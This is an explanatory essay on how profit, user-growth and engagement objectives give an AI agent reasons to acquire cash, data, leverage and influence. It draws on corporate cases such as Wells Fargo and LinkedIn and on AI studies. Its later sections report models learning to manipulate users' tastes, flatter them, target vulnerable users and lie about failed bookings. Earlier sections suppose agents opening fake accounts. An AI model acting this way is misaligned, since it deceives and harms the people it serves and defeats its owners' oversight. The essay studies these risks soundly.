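Jensen's remedy was for a firm to borrow money and hand it to its shareholders, so that its managers would have to pay out future cash as interest or face bankruptcy. Share prices generally rose when firms replaced shares with debt, by up to 21.9% over two days, and fell when they did the reverse. Tax could instead explain this, because US firms can deduct interest from their taxable income, but Jensen replied that prices also rose after some swaps that had no effect on tax. He accepted that debt makes bankruptcy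 more likely and that it helps less in a fast-growing firm with no spare cash.

Holding cash can also be sensible. Jensen notes that outside money may be expensive or unavailable when a firm needs it, and a small business that paid out every spare dollar could fail after one bad month. The oil companies he discusses are a strong example partly because they had so much cash and so few good uses for it. Even so, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* describes his ideas as having transformed how economists understand payouts, and Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits him with helping make the governance of American firms more efficient.

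### What firms did after they added a capital charge

A capital charge on all the owner's money would weaken the incentive to keep cash. If the meal-plan business holds $20,000 in cash at 3% interest, that cash adds $600 a year to its profit. With a 10% charge, the same cash lowers the agent's score by $1,400 a year. The agent would do better to return the cash to the owner, unless it could earn more than 10% on it.

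Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, tested whether human managers respond in this way. He compared 40 firms that had started basing managers' pay on residual income with 40 similar firms that kept traditional pay plans. The table shows how the first group changed after switching, relative to the second, as Biddle and colleagues report it.

| Measure | Relative change |
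|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of assets | +14% |
| Disposals of assets | +100% |
| New investment | −21% |
| Money spent on buying back shares, per share | +112% |
| Dividends per share | +1% (not statistically significant) |

The firms sold more of their assets, bought less, and returned more cash to shareholders, mainly through buybacks. A buyback doesn't commit a firm to paying the same amount the next year, as a higher dividend tends to. Relative to the other firms, their residual income rose by nearly $190 million a year on average. Biddle and colleagues also describe a manufacturer on the US west coast that reportedly paid up to 15% more for parts so that it could stock fewer of them. Previously, its purchasing staff had a reason to cut the price of parts but little reason to limit how many they held.

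These results fit the theory well, but the firms chose their own pay plans, so reverse causation is a problem here too. The firms that switched had been investing more than the others, so part of the 21% fall in investment could be a return to normal. The figures also don't show that shareholders gained. Critics of residual income argue that it makes managers reject good projects that take years to pay off, and some of the lost investment could have been in such projects.

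Later studies found weaker effects. *Long-Run Investment Decisions, Operating Performance, and Shareholder Value Creation* (Hogan and Lewis, 2005) found that firms improved after adopting such plans, but that comparable firms without them improved by a similar amount. However, among firms whose characteristics had made them likely to adopt a plan, those that did so reduced their capital and became more profitable than those that didn't.

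Kleiman's 1999 study of 69 firms found no fall in investment, and Balachandran found none when he pooled the firms in his sample. He had identified 181 firms that adopted residual income and had financial data for 147. He suspected that the pooled figures hid two opposite changes, because some firms had previously paid managers on profit and others on return on investment. As the three purchases showed, a manager who moves to residual income should buy less if previously paid on profit and more if previously paid on return on investment.

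He found roughly this pattern. Compared with the trend a few years earlier, investment fell by about 2% to 3% of total assets at firms that had paid managers based on profit, and rose by about 2% to 4% at firms that had paid them based on return on investment. The difference between the groups held up in all his tests, but the change within each group was often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is some evidence that adding a capital charge to a profit objective reduces what managers buy, but the reduction may be smaller than Wallace's figures suggest.

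A reform in China is a better test of cause and effect, because the government imposed the charge. Regulators had judged state-owned firms partly on return on equity, which is profit divided by the owners' money. From 2010 the central regulator replaced this with a form of residual income, and 14 provincial regulators followed over the next few years. Almost every firm faced the same charge of 5.5% after tax, whatever its own cost of capital.

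He, Liao and Wang (2022) studied 638 of these firms in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*. They reasoned that a firm used to invest until its last project earned just enough to cover its own borrowing rate, and would now invest until the last project earned 5.5%. Firms that borrowed below 5.5% should therefore invest less, and those that borrowed above it should invest more. To test this, they compared firms with high and low interest rates before and after the reform, and made the same comparison where regulators had not yet adopted it.

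Firms with higher interest rates increased their investment by more. A difference of 3.3 percentage points in the interest rate went with a difference of about 0.6 percentage points in investment as a share of assets, which is sizeable because the typical firm invested only 4.6%. The score also made executives more likely to lose their jobs over poor results, although it didn't affect their pay in the same way. Another study, *Does EVA performance evaluation improve the value of cash holdings?*, found that the reform restrained overinvestment and made the cash held by centrally controlled firms more valuable.

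The single rate also reduced return on equity by about 4 to 6 percentage points among firms that borrowed at under 3.5% or over 9.5%. The owner of an AI agent could make the same mistake. At a charge of 5%, the packing machine would score +$10 and the agent would buy it, while at 25% the agent wouldn't even buy the oven.

### Resources that cost the agent nothing

A capital charge only applies to things that appear in the books, and many useful resources don't. Suppose the meal-plan app asks new customers for their phone number, birthday and a list of friends who like cooking. Storing these details costs almost nothing, so an agent rewarded for profit has a reason to collect them all if there is even a small chance they will bring in a sale. The customers bear the harm if the details leak or their friends start to receive adverts.

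A profit objective also doesn't charge the agent for other people's time. Suppose it emails 10,000 people, ten buy a plan, and the rest each spend ten seconds deleting the message. The business earns $70 in the first month, and the people who didn't buy lose about 28 hours in total. An agent rewarded for profit would send the email, and would send another the next week if it expected even one sale.

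Customers' trust is more complicated, because losing it does eventually reduce profit. If the agent tells customers that they can cancel at any time and then makes cancelling difficult, profit may rise this month and fall next year as people warn their friends. But the business never recorded their trust as an asset, so it has nothing to write down when they lose it. The kitchen equipment lowers profit a little each month as it wears out, while the loss of trust lowers profit only when sales fall, and by then the owner may have stopped measuring the agent's performance.

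Owners and governments can put a price on some of these resources. An owner could charge the agent 5 cents for every email, which would turn the $70 gain into a loss of $430. A fine for collecting data without permission works similarly, although the agent would weigh it by the chance of getting caught. Trust is harder to price, because nobody knows how much of it the agent has used until customers leave.

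### Leverage raises profit

The agent may get leverage over customers, suppliers or rivals for free, and using that leverage also increases profit.

Suppose the business buys 500 vegetable boxes a month from a farm that has no other buyers. If the agent pushes the price down by $1 a box, profit rises by $500 a month. An agent that looks a year ahead could spend up to $6,000 to make a farm this dependent, perhaps by paying generously until the farm drops its other customers. The lower price wouldn't change revenue, so an agent rewarded for revenue would want it only because it left more money for outreach.

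Leverage over customers raises both scores. For example, the agent could remove the button that lets people export their recipes, which costs nothing, and then raise the price from $10 to $11. If 50 of the 980 customers leave and the rest stay because they don't want to lose their recipes, monthly revenue rises by $430 and profit by $580.

Getting rid of a rival can be worth much more. In the earlier example of two chocolate makers, each earned about $40,100 when both pursued profit. If one had the market to itself, it would make 9,500 boxes, raise the price from $12.33 to $15.50 and earn $90,250.

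A capital charge might not prevent this. If these are yearly profits and the first firm can buy its rival for $300,000, a 10% charge comes to $30,000 a year, but the firm's profit rises by about $50,000. An agent paid on residual income would still have reason to pursue the takeover, unless the rival asked for more than about $500,000 or a competition authority was likely to block the deal.

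## What does a user-growth objective reward collecting?

An agent scored on user growth gains from every new account, even if the account is fake or its owner never pays or never opens the app. With a revenue or profit objective, a new customer raises the agent's score only by paying.

Suppose the meal-plan business starts July with 1,400 accounts. The agent could open another 100 itself in a few minutes. Revenue and profit wouldn't rise, because nobody would be paying for the new accounts, but user growth would be five times that of an ordinary month.

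### Totals, net additions and active users

An owner can count users in several ways, and each gives the agent a different incentive. The table compares three counts at the end of July with what they would have been otherwise.

| Event in July | Accounts ever opened | Net additions | Active in the last seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people join and use the app every week | +100 | +100 | +100 |
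| 100 people join for a free gift and never come back | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| The agent hides the cancel button, and 100 people who have stopped using the app fail to leave | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| The agent sends reminders, and 100 customers who had drifted away open the app once | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| The agent opens 100 fake accounts and has a program log in to each one weekly | +100 | +100 | +100 |

An agent scored on the number of accounts ever opened has no reason to keep users, because that number doesn't fall when they leave. If the score is net additions, which subtract the people who leave, the agent gains as much from preventing a cancellation as from finding a customer. Counting active users removes the reward for accounts that nobody uses, but it gives the agent a reason to pester people into using them.

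None of these counts excludes a well-made fake account. The owner could count only paying accounts, but the agent could then buy plans with the business's own savings. Each $10 payment would return to the business as revenue, so a fake customer would cost only the $3 a month it takes to serve an account, or less if nobody used it. By comparison, each real newcomer in June reduced that month's profit by $8.

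### Why contact lists become valuable

An agent that wants real users can pay for adverts, or it can get its existing users to invite people they know. Whether invitations are enough depends on a short formula:

*New users per existing user = invitations each user sends × share of invitations that lead someone to join*

If each new user uploads 40 contacts and 3% of them join, each user brings in 1.2 more. If each user invites only five people, the figure is 0.15. Starting with 1,000 users, the two cases soon look very different:

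| | 40 invitations each | 5 invitations each |
|---|---|---|
| First users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People they bring in | 1,200 | 150 |
| People those people bring in | 1,440 | 23 |
| The next round | 1,728 | 3 |
| **Total so far** | **5,368** | **1,176** |

If 3% of invitations lead someone to join, growth sustains itself when users send an average of 34 invitations each, but dies out at 33. Few people would type in 34 addresses by hand, but many would press a button that uploads their whole address book.

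June's adverts cost $10 for each extra customer, so an uploaded list that brings in 1.2 customers saves $12 in advertising, not counting the people those customers invite. The agent therefore has a reason to ask for the list early, tick every name by default and make the skip button hard to see.

Reminders help for the same reason. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of persuading someone to join. If a user has 40 contacts and each gets one email, that user brings in 0.4 new users on average, and growth dies out. Sending each contact three emails raises the average to about 1.19, which is enough to sustain growth.

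Growth like this can't continue for long because friends share many of the same contacts, the keenest people join first and the rest get tired of the emails. If the share of invited people who join drops from 3% to 2%, each user has to invite more than 50 people to sustain growth. An agent scored on user growth would therefore have reason to collect longer contact lists and send more reminders just as people became less interested.

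### Facebook's contact importing

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly", which The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reproduces in full. Bosworth wrote that Facebook's deep belief in connecting people justified all its work on growth, including "all the questionable contact importing practices" and the "subtle language that helps people stay searchable by friends". He held to this even though he acknowledged that someone might die in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook's tools.

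The memo's target of connecting more people more often mixes user growth with engagement. Bosworth wrote that staff usually had to check that a metric wasn't hiding a bigger picture, but that connecting people was perhaps the only area where "the metrics do tell the true story". He also claimed that Facebook would have been less than half its size without aggressive growth tactics, but gave no figures.

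Facebook acquired information about users' contacts, including people who had never joined. In *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages*, Morris (2018) connects Bosworth's phrase to the detailed call logs Facebook had collected from many users. The memo doesn't mention call logs, so the connection is Morris's inference.

After the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and that he had wanted to start a debate. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. Their statements make the memo poor evidence of company policy, but neither man denied, in the remarks The Next Web quotes, that Facebook used these practices. The memo is better evidence of how people can use a growth target to justify collecting contacts than of how much collecting the target caused.

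### Perkins v. LinkedIn

Nine members of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, sued it in 2013 over how it used their email contacts. *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (Koh, 2014), an early ruling by federal judge Lucy Koh, describes contact importing in more detail, going through the sign-up screens one at a time.

If a new member let LinkedIn read their Google contacts, a page headed "Why not invite some people?" listed the contacts who had not yet joined, all preselected. In the members' example, the page showed "1132 Selected". Clicking "Add to Network" sent all of them an invitation. LinkedIn sent a reminder in the member's name to anyone who hadn't joined after a week, and another a week later.

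With lists that long, very few invitations need to succeed. If every new member sent 1,132 invitations, growth would sustain itself as long as more than one recipient in 1,132 joined.

*Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, a second ruling from November 2014 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, repeats a claim by LinkedIn's former head of growth that the members had quoted. He said that in the early days people received an average of about 3.2 emails before they joined, and that this was why the company kept its tool for importing contacts. The average doesn't prove that the third email persuaded anyone, because it covers only people who joined, and some of them might have done so without a reminder.

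One member complained that the invitations were hurting their reputation, and another that the feature had twice invited people whom they had to avoid for ethical reasons. The members also alleged that LinkedIn offered no way to cancel all the reminders at once, so someone with a long list might need hours to stop them.

LinkedIn clearly wanted more members, but a profit target would explain its emails almost as well as a user-growth target. The members alleged that all three of LinkedIn's main sources of revenue (recruiting tools, adverts and subscriptions) depended on how many members it had. They also quoted its 2012 annual report, in which the company credited growth through invitations with keeping its marketing costs relatively low. An agent scored on profit might well have sent the same emails, at least until annoyed members began to leave.

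Koh found that members had agreed to the first invitation but had plausibly not agreed to the reminders, especially because an earlier screen had promised not to email anyone without permission. LinkedIn denied wrongdoing, and no court had found it liable when the parties settled, according to a claim form from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2015).

Koh (2016) approved the settlement of $13 million for about 20.8 million members, or roughly 60 cents each before legal fees. LinkedIn kept the reminders but began telling members about them and let members withdraw invitations. An agent scored on profit would have to subtract the $13 million, while one scored on user growth would lose only the sign-ups that the new warnings prevented.

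### Wells Fargo's account targets

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, targeted the number of accounts rather than the number of customers. From 1998 it focused more on selling extra products to existing customers. It regularly told investors how many accounts and products it had per household, which it called the cross-sell metric. It judged branch employees partly on how many products they sold, and growth in the metric affected some executives' pay.

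The statement of facts that Wells Fargo admitted in its 2020 settlement with the Justice Department describes how employees met their targets. Some forged signatures or used customers' personal details to open accounts without asking. The bank gave credit for certain products only if they passed a test of real use, and employees found ways to pass the tests:

| What the bank required | What employees did |
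|---|---|
| A new account must contain money | Moved money from the customer's existing account, often without consent |
| A bill-payment service must have made a payment | Encouraged customers to make a token payment |
| An online banking profile needs a debit card with a PIN | Opened a card without consent and made up the PIN |

Some employees also changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the customers wouldn't find out. An owner who adds activity tests to stop an AI agent from inflating a user count could have the same problem.

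The CFPB (2016), the US regulator of consumer finance, reported the bank's own estimate that between May 2011 and July 2015 employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of them, under 6%, incurred fees, totalling about $2 million. That is about $1.30 per suspect account, so fees alone would have given a profit maximiser little reason to open them. Including credit cards, the total was over two million accounts. The bank agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million in penalties to the CFPB and two other authorities, and later paid $3 billion to settle the federal investigations.

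The bad accounts stayed in the count for some time. The bank usually closed an unfunded deposit account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could remain open for up to four years. Managers set the next year's target above a total that included the fakes, so employees had to open even more accounts to meet it. In 2013 the cross-sell metric rose by 0.11 products per household, of which 0.04 came from adding another type of product to the count. The rest came from accounts and products that customers had not used for at least a year.

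The target explains more of the conduct here than in the other two cases. Wells Fargo admitted that its sales pressure and excessive goals generally caused the unauthorised and unwanted accounts. The timing supports this. The problem became much worse from 2010, as the goals rose further above what customers wanted, and lasted until the bank dropped its product sales goals in 2016.

But the harm also depended on how high the bank set the targets and what happened to people who missed them. Many employees believed they would get a bad review or lose their jobs. The bank's independent directors, whose lawyers carried out 100 interviews for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), blamed the sales programme and, according to Volkov in *The Axe Falls on Wells Fargo*, a decentralised management structure. Senior managers had another reason to keep the number rising, since they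 presented it to investors as proof that the strategy worked. The SEC found that the published figure included many unused or unauthorised accounts.

An AI agent has no job to lose, but if its owner tells it to get as many accounts as possible, it can never reach its goal. Selection could also work much as it did at the bank, where the division's head held up managers who tolerated sales violations as models of success. If the owner runs 20 agents for a month and keeps the one with the most new accounts, an agent that creates fake accounts has a good chance of being the one kept.

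### Growth that investors pay for

Charging nothing is often the cheapest way to get real users. An agent with investors' money could keep this up, but one that had to cover its costs couldn't do so for long, which is why the user maximiser in the worked example still charged $10.67.

Suppose the meal-plan app becomes free, but serving each account still costs $3 a month, on top of $4,500 in monthly fixed costs. With 10,000 accounts, the app loses $34,500 a month, so $1 million from investors lasts about 29 months. With 100,000 accounts, it loses $304,500 a month, and the same $1 million lasts just over three months. So the more users the agent attracts, the sooner it has to raise money again.

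An agent scored on user growth has a stronger reason to acquire money than one scored on revenue, because free users bring in nothing to pay for the next ones. Like an agent scored only on this month's revenue, it would accept very bad terms, such as giving investors half the company for enough money to fund another three months of free meal plans. Since investors may judge the business by its user count, inflating the count could help the agent raise money as well as improve its score.

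Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue in *Venture Predation* (2023) that investors can profit from this kind of growth even if the business never does. In ordinary *predatory pricing*, a firm sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises its prices to recover the losses. American courts have doubted that firms often try this, because it means taking certain losses for uncertain gains. Wansley and Weinstein reply that a start-up's founders and early investors don't have to wait for those gains, because they can sell their shares to people who expect the company to dominate its market and charge high prices.

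Suppose an early investor pays $1 million for a fifth of the meal-plan business. Free plans drive out its rivals and bring in 100,000 users, and later investors value the company at $10 million. The early investor sells the stake for $2 million. If the app then starts to charge and most users leave, the later investors bear the loss.

The strategy Wansley and Weinstein describe requires later investors to be too optimistic, at least on average. If they expected users to leave when the app began to charge, they would pay less for the shares, and the early investors would have less reason to fund the losses. Predation can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary introductory offer while it is happening, since both involve selling below cost and hoping to charge more later. The argument still matters for an AI agent with a user-growth objective, because such an agent doesn't need the business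 to become profitable either, as long as someone keeps funding the losses.

### Network effects

Early losses can also be a sensible investment. Some products have *network effects*: each user gets more out of the product when other people use it. A messaging app, for example, is of little use to someone until their friends join. The firm may have to give such a product away until enough people use it, and can charge them or sell adverts once they have a reason to stay. Bosworth makes a similar argument about Facebook in his memo. He thought nothing made it as valuable as "having your friends on it".

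Whether this works depends on how many users stay after the free period. Suppose the meal-plan app spends $72 per account over two free years, then charges $10 a month, of which it keeps $7 after the cost of service. If 5% of paying customers leave each month, a customer stays for 20 months on average and earns the app $140. The early losses pay off if everyone accepts the new price. If half the users leave as soon as the app starts charging, it earns only $70 for each account it served for free, slightly less than the $72 it spent. These figures leave out fixed costs and interest, which would raise the share of users it needs to keep even further above half.

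Network effects help because people are less likely to leave a product that their friends use. They help much less if users can easily use two services, since a rival can then attract them without persuading them to give up the first. They also depend on who joins, since a messaging app is more useful to a hundred members of the same family than to a hundred strangers.

Meal plans have weak network effects, because a customer's dinner doesn't improve when someone in another city signs up. Wells Fargo's duplicate accounts had none. LinkedIn is much more likely to have strong ones, since people join to reach other members, and employers pay to search a larger group.

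The same effects also give the firm leverage. If people stay because their friends are on the app, the firm can raise its price or show more adverts without losing many users, and a better rival may struggle to get started. A firm that recovers its early losses this way may do so partly at its users' expense.

User count isn't a good objective even when an owner expects strong network effects and could reasonably accept years of losses. An agent scored on profit over ten years would also give a messaging app away at first if it expected enough people to stay and pay. It would stop giving away meal plans once it saw that too few people would pay for them, while an agent scored on user growth would look for another investor to fund the giveaway.

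## What does an engagement objective reward acquiring from existing users?

An agent scored on engagement can raise its score without finding a single new customer, because total use depends on two numbers:

*Total time = number of users × average time per user*

If 1,000 customers each spend two hours a month in the meal-plan app, the total is 2,000 hours. The agent could double that total by finding another 1,000 customers like them, which would cost $10,000 at June's advertising rate of $10 each. Or it could get its existing customers to spend four hours each, perhaps by having recipe videos play one after another automatically, a change that costs almost nothing.

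An agent can raise the total time customers spend in an app by getting a few of them to use it much more. If 1,000 customers spend a total of 2,000 hours a month in the app, and 20 of them each add 100 hours, or over three hours a day, the total doubles even if the other 980 change nothing. So the agent may gain most from the few people who find it hardest to stop.

If the owner scores average visits per account instead of total visits, new customers can lower the agent's score. June's half-price offer brought in 400 less keen customers, which lowered the average from 12 to 10, and the agent could have restored it by driving them away.

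### Attention, habit, knowledge and influence

To get more of people's attention, the agent needs them to form habits, and it needs personal knowledge about them and influence over what they want. Like attention, these don't appear in the accounts. A customer who habitually opens the app when she is bored needs no advert to bring her back. Personal knowledge helps the agent decide when to send a message and what to put in it, if it has noticed that one customer reads messages at 9 pm and another can't resist cake. Influence lets it steer people towards whatever keeps them in the app longest. All of these add to the agent's leverage over its customers.

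Unlike money, these resources can usually be used without being used up. Once the agent spends $4,000 on adverts, the money is gone, but it can use what it knows about a customer every evening and still know it the next day. Habits do fade, though, and information goes out of date.

Money is less useful to an agent scored on engagement than to one scored on user growth. An app that sells adverts earns more when people stay longer, but the meal-plan business charges a flat $10, so extra hours bring in no revenue and cost a little to serve. An agent scored on profit would try to get customers to use the app enough to keep paying. One scored on engagement would try to get the extra hours anyway, and would have more use for a customer's daily routine than for her address book.

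### How changing people's tastes can pay

An agent can raise engagement by learning what a customer likes and supplying it. An agent that plans far enough ahead can also raise it by changing what she likes.

Suppose the app suggests one item a day. A customer opens half of the soup recipes it suggests but only 30% of the cake videos. Each cake suggestion makes her 5 percentage points more likely to open the next one, up to a maximum of 80%. Over 20 days, the agent can expect these results:

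| Suggestion | Times she opens it | Times she would have opened it with her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Soup every day | 10 | 10 |
| Cake every day | 13.25 | 6 |

Cake does worse than soup at first, catches up on the ninth day and is ahead from the tenth. An agent scored on a single week would stick to soup, while one scored on all 20 days would switch to cake.

The agent's score would rise just as much if the app were teaching her to like vegetables, and she might be grateful for that. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the change she would welcome.

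An agent can learn this strategy without being told about it, because reinforcement learning, a form of training on rewards, can teach a system which actions lead to rewards much later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied this possibility in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or articles to show people. A recommendation can get clicks by matching a user's opinions, or it can change those opinions so that later recommendations get more clicks. They call the second strategy "user tampering".

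This definition of user tampering compares the trained system with a hypothetical one that gets the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone's preferences. The real system is exploiting user tampering if it would make a different recommendation from the hypothetical one in at least one situation. Under this definition, a system can tamper with people without having anything we would call an intention.

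To test whether a system would learn to do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and had a program make 30 recommendations to one user at a time, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing loosely on research into social media, they designed partisan users to become keener on their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

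With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings. It then mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't shift the centrist user's tastes, so it recommended what that user already liked.

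Since Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, the experiment doesn't show how easily real people's opinions shift. The tampering also gained the program little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. But the program learned to tamper each time they repeated the training, which suggests that an agent may learn to manipulate people even when it could do about as well without manipulation.

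Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure what users lose. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over a whole session with simulated users. They then valued the same recommendations by the tastes users had at that moment, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

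| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked ahead got 31% more engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The improvement is partly expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised version on all three measures.

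The researchers had also designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, because users with certain tastes behaved more predictably and were easier to engage. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes too, though less, so a short time horizon doesn't completely remove the problem. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

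### Choosing a chatbot's replies by engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with real users of Chai Research's app, which lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers started with a version of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, that had extra training on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies too bland. They trained a smaller model on the app's logs to estimate how likely a user was to continue the conversation after a given reply. At each turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest estimate.

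This is selection rather than reward training, since the chatbot's own parameters stayed the same. A 30-day test with new users compared the chatbot with each of three versions of the selecting model against the chatbot alone. Retention here means the share of users still chatting on day 30.

| What the selecting model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
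| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, but the gains are large for such a simple method. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

The experiment also suggests how useful users' data is to an agent with this objective. Training the selecting model on ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. An agent scored on engagement would therefore have good reason to store every conversation and encourage users to have more.

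Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating. They didn't measure well-being, so their results don't show whether the extra conversations were good for users, some of whom may have had more fun while others lost sleep.

They also tried choosing replies that users were likely to give a high star rating. This lengthened conversations by only about 1% to 10%, depending on the rating they aimed for. One reason may be that 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which left the model little to learn from. Approval and engagement can also conflict. If a customer asks how long to boil an egg and the app replies "seven minutes", she may give the reply four stars and close the app.

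### Training on users' approval

Experiments that reward approval are therefore only indirect evidence about engagement, but they are still useful because under both objectives the agent can raise its score by influencing the person it serves. El and Zou's simulations also rewarded approval, but the simulated customers chose between pitches and the simulated readers chose between posts, rather than holding a conversation.

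Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied conversations. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

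| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Advice that led to a pleasant experience at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
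| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to do something harmful, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style chats with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded such encouragement. Even when those users were just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from background information about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

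In a business with 1,400 customers, 2% would be 28 people. An owner who read 20 randomly chosen customers' conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing one from any of those 28. The experiment also shows why knowledge about individual users is valuable to such an agent, since the model would have had to treat everyone alike without it. In most of the tests, the users' descriptions included hints that the vulnerable ones were gullible, but the result held without those hints.

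Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

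The experiment had no real users, each conversation lasted only one or two turns, and the settings were chosen because manipulation was expected to be rewarded in them. It is therefore weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real product, but it does show that an agent can gain by targeting vulnerable users even when there are few of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings played a part in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

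OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

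The standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the model.

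OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to hold back future models over problems with their behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say it was trying to make people use ChatGPT for longer. The case is better evidence that user approval can mislead a company with many other safeguards than that an engagement target caused the flattery.

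### Evidence on reliance and engagement targets

*When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen, 2026) describes a March 2026 study in *Science* which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. The study, which had 2,405 participants, also found that sycophantic replies could leave people more convinced that they were right and less likely to take responsibility or try to resolve a disagreement. An April 2026 study in *Nature* found that five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and were more likely to endorse false beliefs.

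These findings support the idea that a chatbot can gain influence over people by agreeing with them. They don't show that agreement keeps people coming back, or that the companies trained their models to maximise engagement.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube, which compete for users' attention, had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in causing harm, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable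 in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that Google, which owns YouTube, said it planned to appeal and Meta said it was considering its options.

The verdict concerned the platforms' design or operation as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from an engagement target. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) notes that it is hard to say how much social media is to blame for young people's distress. It also mentions thousands of similar claims. As with LinkedIn's settlement, an agent scored on engagement would have a reason to care about them only if they led to changes that reduced use.

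Plaintiffs have made similar accusations against chatbot companies. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, alleges that it designed them "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. The company has said that it prioritises users' safety. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled a separate lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself, but the settlement doesn't establish that her allegations were true. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a complaint in which the family of a 15-year-old boy alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement.

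### Would a retention target reward usefulness?

One reply to these worries is that engagement is a bad objective only when an owner measures it over too short a period. People eventually abandon products that waste their time. If the owner scores the agent on whether customers are still using the app a year later, the agent has a reason to give them something useful.

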